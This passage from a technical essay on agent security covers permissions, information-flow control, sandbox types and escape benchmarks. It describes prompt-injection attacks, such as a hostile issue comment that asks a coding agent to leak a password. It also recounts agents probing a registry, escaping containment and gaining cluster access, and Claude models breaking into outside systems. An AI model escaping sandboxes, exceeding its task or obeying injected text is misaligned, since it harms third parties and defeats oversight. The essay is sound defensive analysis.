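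CoSAI responds by recommending narrower permissions. Each permission should name the person the agent acts for, the action, the resource and the conditions, and an agent that delegates work should pass on less authority than it holds. Designers can also restrict an otherwise permitted action based on where its data came from. Some attacks get past both measures. If a comment on issue 212 persuades the coding agent to write a subtle security bug into its fix, the agent still edits the right file and pushes it to the right repository. A rule that blocked this would also stop the agent from doing its job, so only code review, or a model that detects the manipulation, can catch the attack.

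### Enforcement code is more dependable than the model

A deterministic rule produces the same decision however an attacker phrases the request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that people can explain a decision by pointing to the rule, and can check the rule and its enforcement against a specification. They can also tighten the rule predictably. If enforcement is correct, removing a permitted action never allows an action that the policy already excluded, whereas retraining a model doesn't guarantee that earlier restrictions will hold.

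Anthropic's experience supports the premise only for some code. Across its products, the company's own allowlist proxy failed, but the standard components held. These included hypervisors, which run virtual machines, and gVisor, which puts a protective layer between a container and the operating system. Anthropic attributes the difference to the years skilled attackers had spent testing the standard components before agents existed. It advises other builders to be wary of whatever they write themselves.

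The incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face complicates that advice. Green (2026), a cryptographer who describes himself as an outsider to AI safety, assesses the arguments about the incident in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* He recounts that agents began probing for a way onto the internet around April 2026. Their only permitted route to the network was Artifactory, a commercial package registry that OpenAI had not written. By late May they had found several previously unknown flaws in it and combined them to get out.

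The distinction between standard and home-made code is therefore too simple. Many companies use Artifactory, but it mainly stores and fetches packages, whereas a hypervisor's main job is to keep programs apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly warns against containment that depends on large, general-purpose services. The package registry on the coding agent's allowlist deserves the same suspicion, particularly if the developer's company runs a shared copy.

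People also failed to maintain the enforcement. According to Green, an OpenAI team saw an agent posting on the improvised message board in late May and did nothing. The company acted in early July, after the agents' traffic crashed the server. It then rebuilt the server without patching a weeks-old flaw in the operating system, and by 19 July the agents had administrator access to a research cluster.

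In other cases the limit was missing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during security tests. The evaluators assumed the test environment was isolated, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic notified the affected parties, searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases, and found none as severe. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment before the first run would probably have revealed the error.

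The most serious objection to this premise is that capable agents could make software flaws much easier to find. Ordinary software has undiscovered flaws, and its owners rely partly on the skill and time needed to find them. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester's view that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is no longer enough to contain a cyber-capable agent. Green, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, adds that the instructions agents left for one another in the shared package cache changed what the recipients did. He compares this to the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, with email or shared documents in place of the cache.

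*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the incident violated established principles and so doesn't show that containment is inherently ineffective. This is fair, given the unguarded path through the registry, but almost any escape can be explained afterwards as incomplete enforcement. Whether people can enforce the principles completely against a highly capable agent is an empirical question, and the paper acknowledges that such systems are difficult to build and validate.

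The premise is strongest for small, purpose-built components facing an outside attacker who has manipulated a model of ordinary skill. It is weaker where enforcement runs through large shared services and the agent itself is good at finding flaws. Even there, training alone is no substitute, because the agents that escaped had also failed to stay within their task. OpenAI had switched off some of the model's safeguards for those runs, so the incident is not a fair comparison of the two kinds of defence.

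### Limits can be tight and still leave the agent useful

OpenAI's default settings for its coding agent, Codex, show the compromises a developer has to make. The agent can write inside the project folder, except in directories that hold its own configuration and the version-control settings. It has no network access. It can read most of the computer, because compilers and build tools depend on files scattered across it. OpenAI accepts that the agent may therefore be able to read files containing passwords, and that it can't download libraries without network access.

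NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* similarly treats network controls and limits on writing files as mandatory, but only recommends limits on reading files outside the project. The guidance comes from the company's red team, a group that attacks systems to test them. The coding agent in the running example has a stricter file boundary. It can read only what the developer has made available in its container, so she must first install the tools it needs there.

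Zhao and colleagues measured how much such limits interfere with useful work. They added two layers to OpenClaw running GPT-5.3-Codex. One filtered text before the model read it, and the other checked each tool call before it ran and could allow it, block it or send it to a person. Together the layers stopped every attack in the benchmark from achieving its goal. On ordinary tasks they interrupted 1.00% of 899 tool calls, or about nine. But the researchers designed the defence around their own benchmark, and an attacker who had studied the filter would be a harder test. The researchers warn against reading the result as a general claim about safety.

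Fixed limits suit tasks that are known in advance, but an agent's task changes as it works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with Android apps, which do a known set of jobs, so a developer can list the permissions an app needs before anyone installs it. A user describes an agent's task in ordinary language, and the permissions it needs may become clear only halfway through. For example, an agent fixing issue 212 may find that the tests need a database on another server. A policy loose enough to allow for every such discovery would restrict the agent very little.

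Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, argues that in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). He thinks OpenAI should have reassessed the agent's tools, and whether to let it continue, each time it acquired a new capability.

The paper explains why it is hard to derive the policy automatically from the user's request. A policy that a program can enforce must refer to definite things, such as a file path or a network address, while a user writes something like "don't share sensitive data". Someone has to decide which files are sensitive and what counts as sharing. Under the paper's ideal test, the user's sentence and the formal policy would allow and forbid the same actions in every situation the agent could reach. Natural language is too ambiguous for a program to check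 this with certainty, and systems that use a model to translate the request generally don't validate the result. If the model made a mistake, the enforcement code would apply the wrong permissions.

Rules that take account of earlier actions solve part of the problem without needing to translate the user's request. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a sandbox from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that sends shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints with a shared history. An administrator can allow the agent to push code only after the tests pass, or cap its payments at $100 a day. The agent's permissions therefore change with its progress, though the rules stay the same. But when the user gives the agent direct access to files, its use of them bypasses the checkpoints and isn't recorded in the history, so the rules can't take account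 of it.

This flexibility makes the third premise harder to meet. Marc Brooker, who wrote about the design for AWS, acknowledges that its interpreters and network code enlarge the trusted computing base, and that a bug in them could let an action bypass the policy. He also concedes that the rules can be hard to read and write. AWS offers instructions that help coding agents write them, but unless a person checks the result, the translation is again unvalidated.

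For most coding tasks, a cautious arrangement starts with narrow permissions and widens them on request, with the decision made outside the agent. If the tests need the extra database, the agent can ask for access to that one address, and the developer can grant it for the session. This satisfies the paper's rule that outside text must never be able to expand permissions by itself, as long as the developer considers the request properly.

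### Approval by people and by models

That condition is hard to meet. The 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is weak evidence of how careful users were. A better measure would be the share of harmful requests that people approve, which Anthropic's post does not give. The fatigue Anthropic observed is more direct evidence. NVIDIA warns of the same problem, and considers it inadequate to approve an exception once and then allow it repeatedly.

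Approval also works less well when users can't judge what they are approving. A programmer can usually tell what a shell command will delete, but an office worker using Claude Cowork often can't. For such users, Anthropic recommends an always-on boundary set by an administrator. It also points out a weakness in Claude Code's design, where a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. A persuasive injection or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

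Automated approval doesn't get tired, but most of the commands it blocks can still be harmless if overeager actions, those that go beyond what the user asked for, are rare. Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If one command in 1,000 were overeager, then among 100,000 commands it would catch about 83 of the 100 bad ones and block about 400 good ones. Only about one block in six would be correct, and a person reviewing the blocks would soon come to expect false alarms. Alderson quotes an August 2026 admission by Anthropic of a similar problem in another setting. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

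The 83% figure is also for a model overstepping on its own, so it gives little evidence of how the classifier handles text written to deceive it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers prepared one input against the main model and another against the guard model, and combined them to get past both. The paper also makes a more basic objection to using a model as the reference monitor, which is that nobody can state exactly which actions such a monitor will allow, so nobody can prove that it enforces the intended policy.

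Both forms of approval work better when a fixed boundary already handles the routine cases. The developer then sees a request only when the coding agent tries to do something outside the container's limits, such as connect to a new network address. With fewer requests to review, she can give each one more thought. Anthropic likewise describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for it.

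## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but not what it does with data it is allowed to read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends information-flow control to close this gap. Suppose the cloned project's tests need a database, and the developer has put the password in a settings file in the project folder. The agent can read the file because the tests won't run without it. It can also post comments on the public issue tracker because the developer wants progress reports there. If a stranger's comment on issue 212 asks the agent to post the password and the model complies, the container, the proxy and the tool server will permit every step.

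### Two rules about combining access

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker whose text reaches such an agent can make it send the private data out. Willison distrusted products that claim to filter out 95% of attacks, calling that rate a failing grade in web security, and told users to avoid the combination altogether.

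The coding agent breaks this rule because it reads strangers' text, can open the settings file, and can post in public. A single tool server can provide all three abilities. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues, read private repositories, and create pull requests. Blocking every route out for data is also hard, because loading an image or showing the user a link can send data to an attacker.

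Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's warning. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's rule covers more than theft. If the project's code is public and the developer replaces the real password with one for an empty test database, the agent has little to steal. That satisfies Willison's rule, but the agent can still push to the developer's repository, which is arguably a sensitive system, and a hostile comment could lead it to push a harmful change.

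She can comply with Meta's rule by removing any one of the properties. Meta suggests filtering an internal coding agent's input by author, but here strangers wrote both the issue and the code, so the filter would remove most of the task. She could withhold the password and push access, then collect the finished fix from the folder herself. Or she could let the agent read everything but approve each push and comment herself. This interferes least with the work, but Meta notes that a compliant design can still fail if the user blindly confirms a warning.

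Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. The coding agent could read the issue and download libraries first, then lose its outside connections before the settings file appears. The loss has to be permanent because the hostile comment is still in the model's input.

Both rules are easy to apply because they depend only on what an agent could do. For the same reason, they don't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. An agent with all three properties needs supervision whether it is about to post the password or the words "fixed in the latest commit".

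### Labels and the check before an action

Information-flow control labels data and uses the labels to restrict where the data may go. Computer scientists developed the method for ordinary programs in the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, adapts it to AI agents. In the paper's scheme, an integrity label records whether data came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read it.

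When data mix, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one file, and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a text based on both. With *I* for integrity and *R* for the set of permitted readers, the rule is:

(*I*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*I*₂, *R*₂) = (*I*₁ ⊔ *I*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

The symbol ⊔ means "combined with", and *I*₁ ⊔ *I*₂ is trusted only if both parts are trusted.

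A model also mixes the data it reads, and nobody can say for certain which part of its input produced a given sentence. The orchestration code therefore gives the model's output the combined label of everything the model read.

Before each tool call, a reference monitor compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic examples:

- **Integrity:** the agent may take a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted.
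- **Confidentiality:** the agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data.

With the confidentiality policy alone, a hostile comment could still trigger actions but couldn't send secrets to people who aren't allowed to read them. The integrity policy alone would let secrets leave only when no untrusted text had influenced the decision to send them, so the user presumably wanted to share them.

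### A poisoned comment, step by step

In the running example, the developer's messages are trusted and contain nothing secret. Anyone can read the issue tracker or write on it. Only the developer may read the settings file, which she wrote.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the model's whole input |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for a fix to issue 212 | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
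| The tool server returns the issue, including a comment that asks for the password | Untrusted, anyone may read | Untrusted, anyone may read |
| The agent opens the settings file | Trusted, developer only | Untrusted, developer only |
| The model proposes a comment containing the password | Untrusted, developer only | Untrusted, developer only |

The monitor then checks the proposed comment. The comment fails the integrity policy because untrusted text may have influenced it, and it fails the confidentiality policy because the tracker is public. Rewording the hostile comment would not help the attacker, since the monitor checks only labels.

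Now suppose nobody has planted a hostile comment, and the agent tries to post "fixed in the latest commit". Its input has the same labels, so the monitor blocks this post too. The monitor also blocks the push, because the agent wrote the fix after reading a stranger's issue. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. With these checks on, a basic agent's completion rate on the chat tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

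### Planning without reading untrusted text

An agent can avoid some of this loss if its main model never reads the untrusted text. In the "dual LLM" pattern, which Costa and colleagues credit to Willison, the main model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted data.

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and others introduced in 2025, the planning model sees the user's request and writes the plan for the whole task as a Python program. An interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call against the policies. *ToolFence* (2026) describes how CaMeL carries a record of each value's origin and permitted uses from one step to the next, while the quarantined model turns free text into structured values. For Christodorescu and colleagues, another benefit is that standard security tools can analyse the program.

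For issue 212, the program might fetch the issue, use the quarantined model to extract the name of the function that crashes, and search the project for that name. The hostile comment could make the quarantined model return the wrong name, but it could not add a step that opens the settings file, because the planner finished the program before the agent fetched the comment. A complete plan made in advance suits a bank transfer better than a bug fix, though, because a programmer rarely knows which lines to change until she has read the code.

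FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, chooses its actions one at a time. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the model's current input, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. It can also query a quarantined model about the contents and require the answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

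The format becomes part of the label, so a policy can treat a yes-or-no answer differently from free text. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. The quarantined model returns yes or no. If the answer is yes, it also puts the details in a second variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading. A hostile email could still create a false appointment, but it couldn't make the planner forward her other emails.

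### Benchmark results and the cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with attacks built from 36 malicious goals. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent without checks. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policy checks off and none with them on. The benchmark had counted three successes against the full system, but the researchers reviewed them and rejected them as misjudged or harmless.

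The researchers had labelled as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. A company deploying an agent has no list of the fields attackers will use, so the result of zero shows only that the enforcement works when the labels are right.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL with newer models and built a successor called RANDORI. They also quote results for TypeGuard, which enforces similar rules through the type system of the programming language Haskell. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody is attacking. The four-suite figures are simple averages of the published results.

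| Agent | AgentDojo tasks | Checks off | Checks on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, GPT-4o | Four suites | 84.3% | 41.9% | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Four suites | 60.6% | 50.0% | Costa and colleagues |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Banking | 66.7% | 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |
| TypeGuard | Chat | 71.4% | 38.1% | Garby and colleagues |
| RANDORI, GPT-5.2 | Banking | Always on | 75.0% | Garby and colleagues |

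Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies. A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would also want to know that it completes 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 84.3% for an unprotected agent.

These defences may reduce an agent's performance less when the model is better. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent doubled to 16 points. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects the same for CaMeL as models improve at planning and writing code, but the reruns give little support for this. With its checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with each of two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, which suggests that its policies limit it more than the model's skill does. *ToolFence* also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, because it has to generate long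 programs.

RANDORI does better largely because it allows endorsement, an explicit instruction to treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. If a user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on his website and send him $50, the payment tool has to receive untrusted data from that website. The planner writes any endorsements into its program before it sees outside data. It also tests the program on made-up data first, so that error messages from the real data can't influence the plan. Removing endorsement lowered completion from 75.0% to 62.5% with the model Qwen3.7-plus.

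Across three models, RANDORI resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Its advantage over CaMeL is less certain than it looks in the table, because RANDORI enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies. The banking suite also has only 16 tasks, each run three times, and the 95% margins of error are around ±20 points or more.

Garby and colleagues also separated the effect of the labels from the effect of planning in advance. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that would not normally appear in the plan, so planning in advance should defeat it without any labels. But CaMeL with its checks off still failed twice in this group. The user had asked it to follow the instructions in a file. The planner wrote a program that read the instructions and carried out each one, so whoever wrote the file regained control of the agent's actions.

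*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks. PIGuard, a filter, had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones got past it. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Task completion fell by at most seven points with ROPE, which also tracks where data came from, and with Progent, which limits tool calls to those the user's request seems to need. No more than 11% of attacks on either succeeded for any type of task. Four of ROPE's five authors also worked on *AutoDojo*, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful.

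### Sub-agents and their reports

Many agents delegate parts of a task to sub-agents, which are separate model sessions with their own input. Anthropic points out that a sub-agent can read untrusted content and return structured facts instead of the raw text, much as a quarantined model does. For issue 212, it could return a file name, a line number and the type of error. The sub-agent should have no tools that could do harm, since the hostile comment may well take control of it.

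Anthropic also warns of trust escalation, where the main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than a raw tool result because the report came from within the same system. If the report has a free-text field for a suggested fix, a hostile instruction can pass through it word for word, and the main agent would then treat it as the sub-agent's own advice.

The same mistake can occur between separate agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a hostile instruction that passes from a database to an email agent, whose planning model reads it directly and sends private information to the attacker. CaMeL's planner is safe only if its request comes from a trusted user, and a message from another agent may not meet that condition. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, describe a longer, hypothetical attack. A poisoned comment on a pull request enters a reviewing agent's summary, the system stores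 the summary and later retrieves it as trusted context, and a third agent deploys malicious code because of it. Each step resembles attacks that researchers have demonstrated.

To avoid trust escalation, the orchestration code should give a sub-agent's report the combined label of everything the sub-agent read. A report on issue 212 is untrusted even if the sub-agent formats it neatly. The policy can make exceptions for narrow formats, such as a line number, which cannot contain an instruction. The attacker may still choose which number the main agent sees.

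A policy that makes an exception for yes-or-no answers about a secret should limit their number. One answer reveals at most one bit, but 20 answers can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, or just over a million, which is enough to identify any six-digit code.

### Writing policies for vague requests

Someone still has to decide what the labels and policies should be. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. A policy of least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. If it clears its context before working out a new policy, it loses what it has learned. If it keeps the context, text from strangers may influence the permissions it gets.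 The researchers leave this problem open, but suggest writing policies in languages that let a program work out how each new rule changes the agent's overall privileges.

Labels are also less useful when a tool can do almost anything, like the coding agent's main tool, a shell that can run any command. In Costa and colleagues' scheme, a tool's result takes the labels of everything the tool might have read. A test run might read the strangers' code and the settings file, so its output is untrusted and only the developer may see it, even if it is just "3 tests passed". The completion rates above may be too optimistic for a coding agent, because AgentDojo's banking tools each do one job, such as sending money or reading a file. The developer could get more precise labels by giving the agent narrower tools, or by making the settings file available only to the tests that need it.

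More precise tracking inside the model would also help. Costa and colleagues mention research on identifying which inputs influenced a response and regenerating the response from those inputs alone, so that it can carry a less restrictive label. They did not use this in FIDES, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still lists separating sources inside a model as a research challenge.

A user's request can be too vague to protect. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they leave to outside content. "Pay the bill in this file" specifies the action but leaves the amount and the payee to the file. "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" leaves even the action open. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the request left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific groups. Progent and another defence, DRIFT, protected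 the vaguest requests well, but often by allowing only tools that read data, which prevents the agent from doing most of what is on a to-do list.

Both of RANDORI's failures came from a request of this kind. The user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request. Labels can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one that arrives by the same route. Removing endorsement blocked the attack, but it would block real bills too. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's original evaluation had run into the same case, and they regard it as a limit of information-flow control. Similarly, if the developer tells the agent to follow whatever instructions are in issue 212, a policy has little to enforce, but "fix the crash, and change only the parser" gives the policy a definite limit.

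### Flaws in the tracking code

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels and the code that passes on and enforces them as part of the trusted computing base. An ordinary bug in that code can defeat the protection against manipulation. Garby and colleagues found several bugs in CaMeL's interpreter by studying the software, not from attacks.

In one case, the interpreter tightened a variable's label only when the program changed the variable, so it missed information that an unchanged variable can reveal. For example, if a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low, anyone who sees the variable unchanged knows that the balance is high. RANDORI avoids this flaw because its language passes labels on at every step of a computation, including the label of the condition being tested.

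Another flaw in CaMeL was that the code that restarts a program after an error ran outside the label tracking. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can leak one bit. CaMeL's designers knew about this and censored the error messages to reduce the leak, but censoring them gives no formal guarantee. RANDORI keeps the whole retry loop inside the tracked language.

The simplest bug broke the rule for combining labels. When a program inserted an untrusted value into text, the interpreter treated the value as trusted. An attacker could exploit this without deceiving the planner, because the monitor would allow the action based on the trusted label. The fix is again to pass on the untrusted label.

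To rule out such bugs, Garby and colleagues wrote RANDORI's interpreter in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved a form of noninterference, which means roughly that changing a secret can't change the probability of anything an outsider sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. FIDES offers a weaker guarantee, which covers data the agent passes on directly but not what an outsider could infer from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive for practical use.

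The proof does not show that people have labelled the data sources correctly or put a check on every sensitive tool. It also doesn't cover attacks that alter the program that keeps the labels. Zou and colleagues point out that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs its policy engine in the same process as the agent. In the running example, the orchestration code shares a container with the project's tests. If that code also kept the labels, a malicious test might be able to mark the database password as public, even if the model never read any hostile text. The label-tracking code should therefore run outside the container, as the proxy and the credential broker do.

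## Isolating the code an agent runs

The proxy and the credential broker work only if the programs inside the container, including tests written by strangers, can't compromise them. Whether those programs stay inside depends on how engineers isolated the container and which parts of the agent they put in it.

### Why checks on tool calls are not enough

The orchestration code receives each tool call before it runs, so it can check the call first. This can work well for a tool that does one job, such as updating an issue. A shell command is harder to judge because it can start other programs. When the agent asks to run the test suite, the orchestration code receives one short, ordinary command. The test runner may then start dozens of processes, which don't go through the check because they aren't tool calls.

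NVIDIA's red team argues for enforcement by the operating system because once a command has started another program, the application that approved the command can neither monitor nor control what the new program does. Attackers often exploit this by using a permitted program to run a forbidden one. Coding agents also routinely write and run throwaway scripts, so even with a list of approved commands, the developer knows little about what will actually run.

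The operating system doesn't have this limitation, because a program can open a file or a network connection only by making a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The same is true of any program it starts, so a rule that the kernel enforces covers every process in the sandbox, however it started. NVIDIA expects such rules to make lists of blocked commands redundant, except as a backup in case the sandbox is misconfigured.

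There is some evidence that lists of forbidden commands work badly on their own. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, one of which tested 1,709 such lists collected from GitHub. A language model proposed ways to bypass each list, and the researchers tested these bypasses in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. The survey doesn't report how many of the lists were a project's only defence, but a control with that failure rate is unsuitable as a boundary.

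Longer lists would not help much, because hostile code can rename a program or bring its own version, as *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) points out. The paper's Linux sandbox still looks at the commands a program runs, but only as a signal. For example, it can detect that the libraries are installed and the tests are about to start, and then cut off network access for the rest of the run.

### Types of isolation

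An operating-system sandbox runs a program directly on the laptop under a restrictive policy. On macOS, a built-in framework called Seatbelt checks the program's file and network access. On Linux, bubblewrap gives the program a limited view of the file system, and seccomp filters the system calls it may make.

Programs in a container have their own view of the laptop, but their system calls still go straight to the laptop's kernel. gVisor puts a second, partial kernel in between. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. A virtual machine (VM) has its own complete kernel, running on virtual hardware that a hypervisor provides. Small versions called microVMs, such as Firecracker, leave out most of the virtual devices, so they start quickly and expose less code to attack.

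The table draws on Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for developers, and on start-up times listed by Wang and Zheng.

| Type | Shared with the host | What an attacker must break | Start-up | Cost while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Kernel, and any files the policy leaves open | The kernel, or a gap in the policy | About 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Very low |
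| Container | Kernel | The kernel, the container software or a careless setting | About 300 ms (Docker without administrator rights) | Low |
| gVisor | Kernel, but with little direct access to it | gVisor, then the kernel through a narrow opening | About 200 ms | Almost none for pure computation; up to 10–200 times slower when opening and closing many files |
| MicroVM | Hardware and hypervisor | The hypervisor or its virtual devices | About 100 ms (Firecracker) | Under 5 MiB of extra memory |
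| Full VM | Hardware and hypervisor | The hypervisor or its more numerous virtual devices | A full operating-system boot | High |

The start-up times are approximate, and one of the two researchers who listed them works for the company behind a competing sandbox. Start-up time matters most if every command gets a new sandbox. An agent that runs 40 commands a minute would wait 12 seconds of each minute for new containers, but just over one second for bubblewrap. The coding agent's container stays up for the whole session, so the developer waits for it to start only once.

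Isolation often adds little delay compared with the time the model takes to answer. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20–40% slower, while each model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. The slowdown can matter more for a coding agent, because installing libraries and running tests can involve opening thousands of small files, which is where gVisor is slowest.

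Experts don't fully agree on how to rank these types of isolation. Anthropic's guide rates both gVisor and VMs "excellent" if set up correctly, but warns that a VM's isolation depends on the quality of its hypervisor and device code. NVIDIA prefers full virtualisation and considers gVisor's guarantees potentially weaker. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) accepts that microVMs isolate better than containers, but leaves open whether they isolate better than Seatbelt. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, but that kernel also enforces Seatbelt's policy, so the comparison depends on what the attacker is trying to do.

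Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark, so measurements can't yet show which design is safest. Rankings are based instead on how much code an attacker can reach. That is a good reason to prefer a separate kernel for code as unpredictable as a stranger's tests, but it doesn't show how much safer the separate kernel is.

Settings can matter as much as the type of isolation. Anthropic's guide calls the strength of a container "setup dependent". A well-configured container runs its programs as an unprivileged user, makes the system files read-only and connects to the network only through a proxy. A developer who gives the container access to the control socket of her container software in effect gives it control of the laptop. Even a VM doesn't protect the files in a folder if she gives it full access to that folder.

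### How containers hold up against capable agents

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could escape from containers with known weaknesses. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks in three layers: four concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight concern the software that runs a single container, and six concern the kernel.

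In each task, a model has a shell inside a container where the researchers have planted one weakness. They tell the model to escape, but not what the weakness is. It succeeds if it reads a particular file outside the container. The container runs inside a VM, so a model that escapes the container is still confined.

An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long each would take a security professional. In the original tests, each model had five attempts at each task.

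- **Levels 1 and 2** (under 30 minutes for a professional): large models had high success rates.
- **Level 3:** the best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each succeeded in 40% of attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 26–56%.
- **Levels 4 and 5:** no model succeeded.

The easy tasks are the most relevant to developers because they reproduce configuration mistakes that people make in real tools and prototypes. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, and models did better when they could use more tokens (the units of text a model processes). An attacker who can steer an agent might therefore let it keep trying.

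The researchers soon revised the paper because Claude Mythos Preview had saturated the public tasks. It succeeded at least once on all 18, including the two levels where every model in the original tests had failed. The paper compares this 100% with Opus 4.5's 56%, but the first figure is the share of tasks solved at least once and the second is the share of attempts that succeeded. Mythos Preview failed 14 times, each time after the sandbox had stopped responding. If it made five attempts at each task, it succeeded in 76 of 90, or 84%. The improvement is therefore large but smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. Some of it may come from the higher token limit, which was 100 million per attempt, 40 times the original.

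Every task in the benchmark contains a known flaw that the researchers put there, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would escape a patched and carefully configured container, or whether models can discover new flaws. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that the original tests found no new flaws, and that AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations. The benchmark also excludes escapes from VMs, and the researchers ran it with almost no monitoring. In a real deployment, monitoring might catch an agent that crashes its sandbox.

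During the benchmark's development, models also found four unintended routes to the file, which the researchers then closed. If specialists can leave such gaps in a test environment, a developer setting up a container on her laptop probably will too.

Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. NVIDIA recommends virtualisation but doesn't make it mandatory. For the coding agent, the stricter advice seems right if the model is strong, because a manipulated model can look for weaknesses in its particular container, while a hostile library brings only the attacks its author wrote. Putting the container inside a microVM adds little overhead, and a flaw in the container's kernel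 then no longer exposes the laptop directly. However, agents have escaped from VMs as well, according to *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026).

### Anthropic's three designs

The right type of isolation also depends on who is using the agent. Anthropic designed different isolation for each of three products, mainly because their typical users differ in how well they can judge what the agent is about to do.

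The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's own servers and discards the files after each session. None of this code runs on the user's computer, so nobody has to approve commands. Here Anthropic is concerned with protecting its own systems and protecting customers from one another. The isolation also sharply limits Claude's usefulness, because Claude has no lasting workspace and can't open the user's files.

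Claude Code has to run on the developer's machine, where her files and tools are. Anthropic first relied on her approval, which it thought workable because developers can read shell commands and already install software from strangers several times a week. It later added a local sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, which cut permission prompts by 84% but still leaves decisions on exceptions to the developer.

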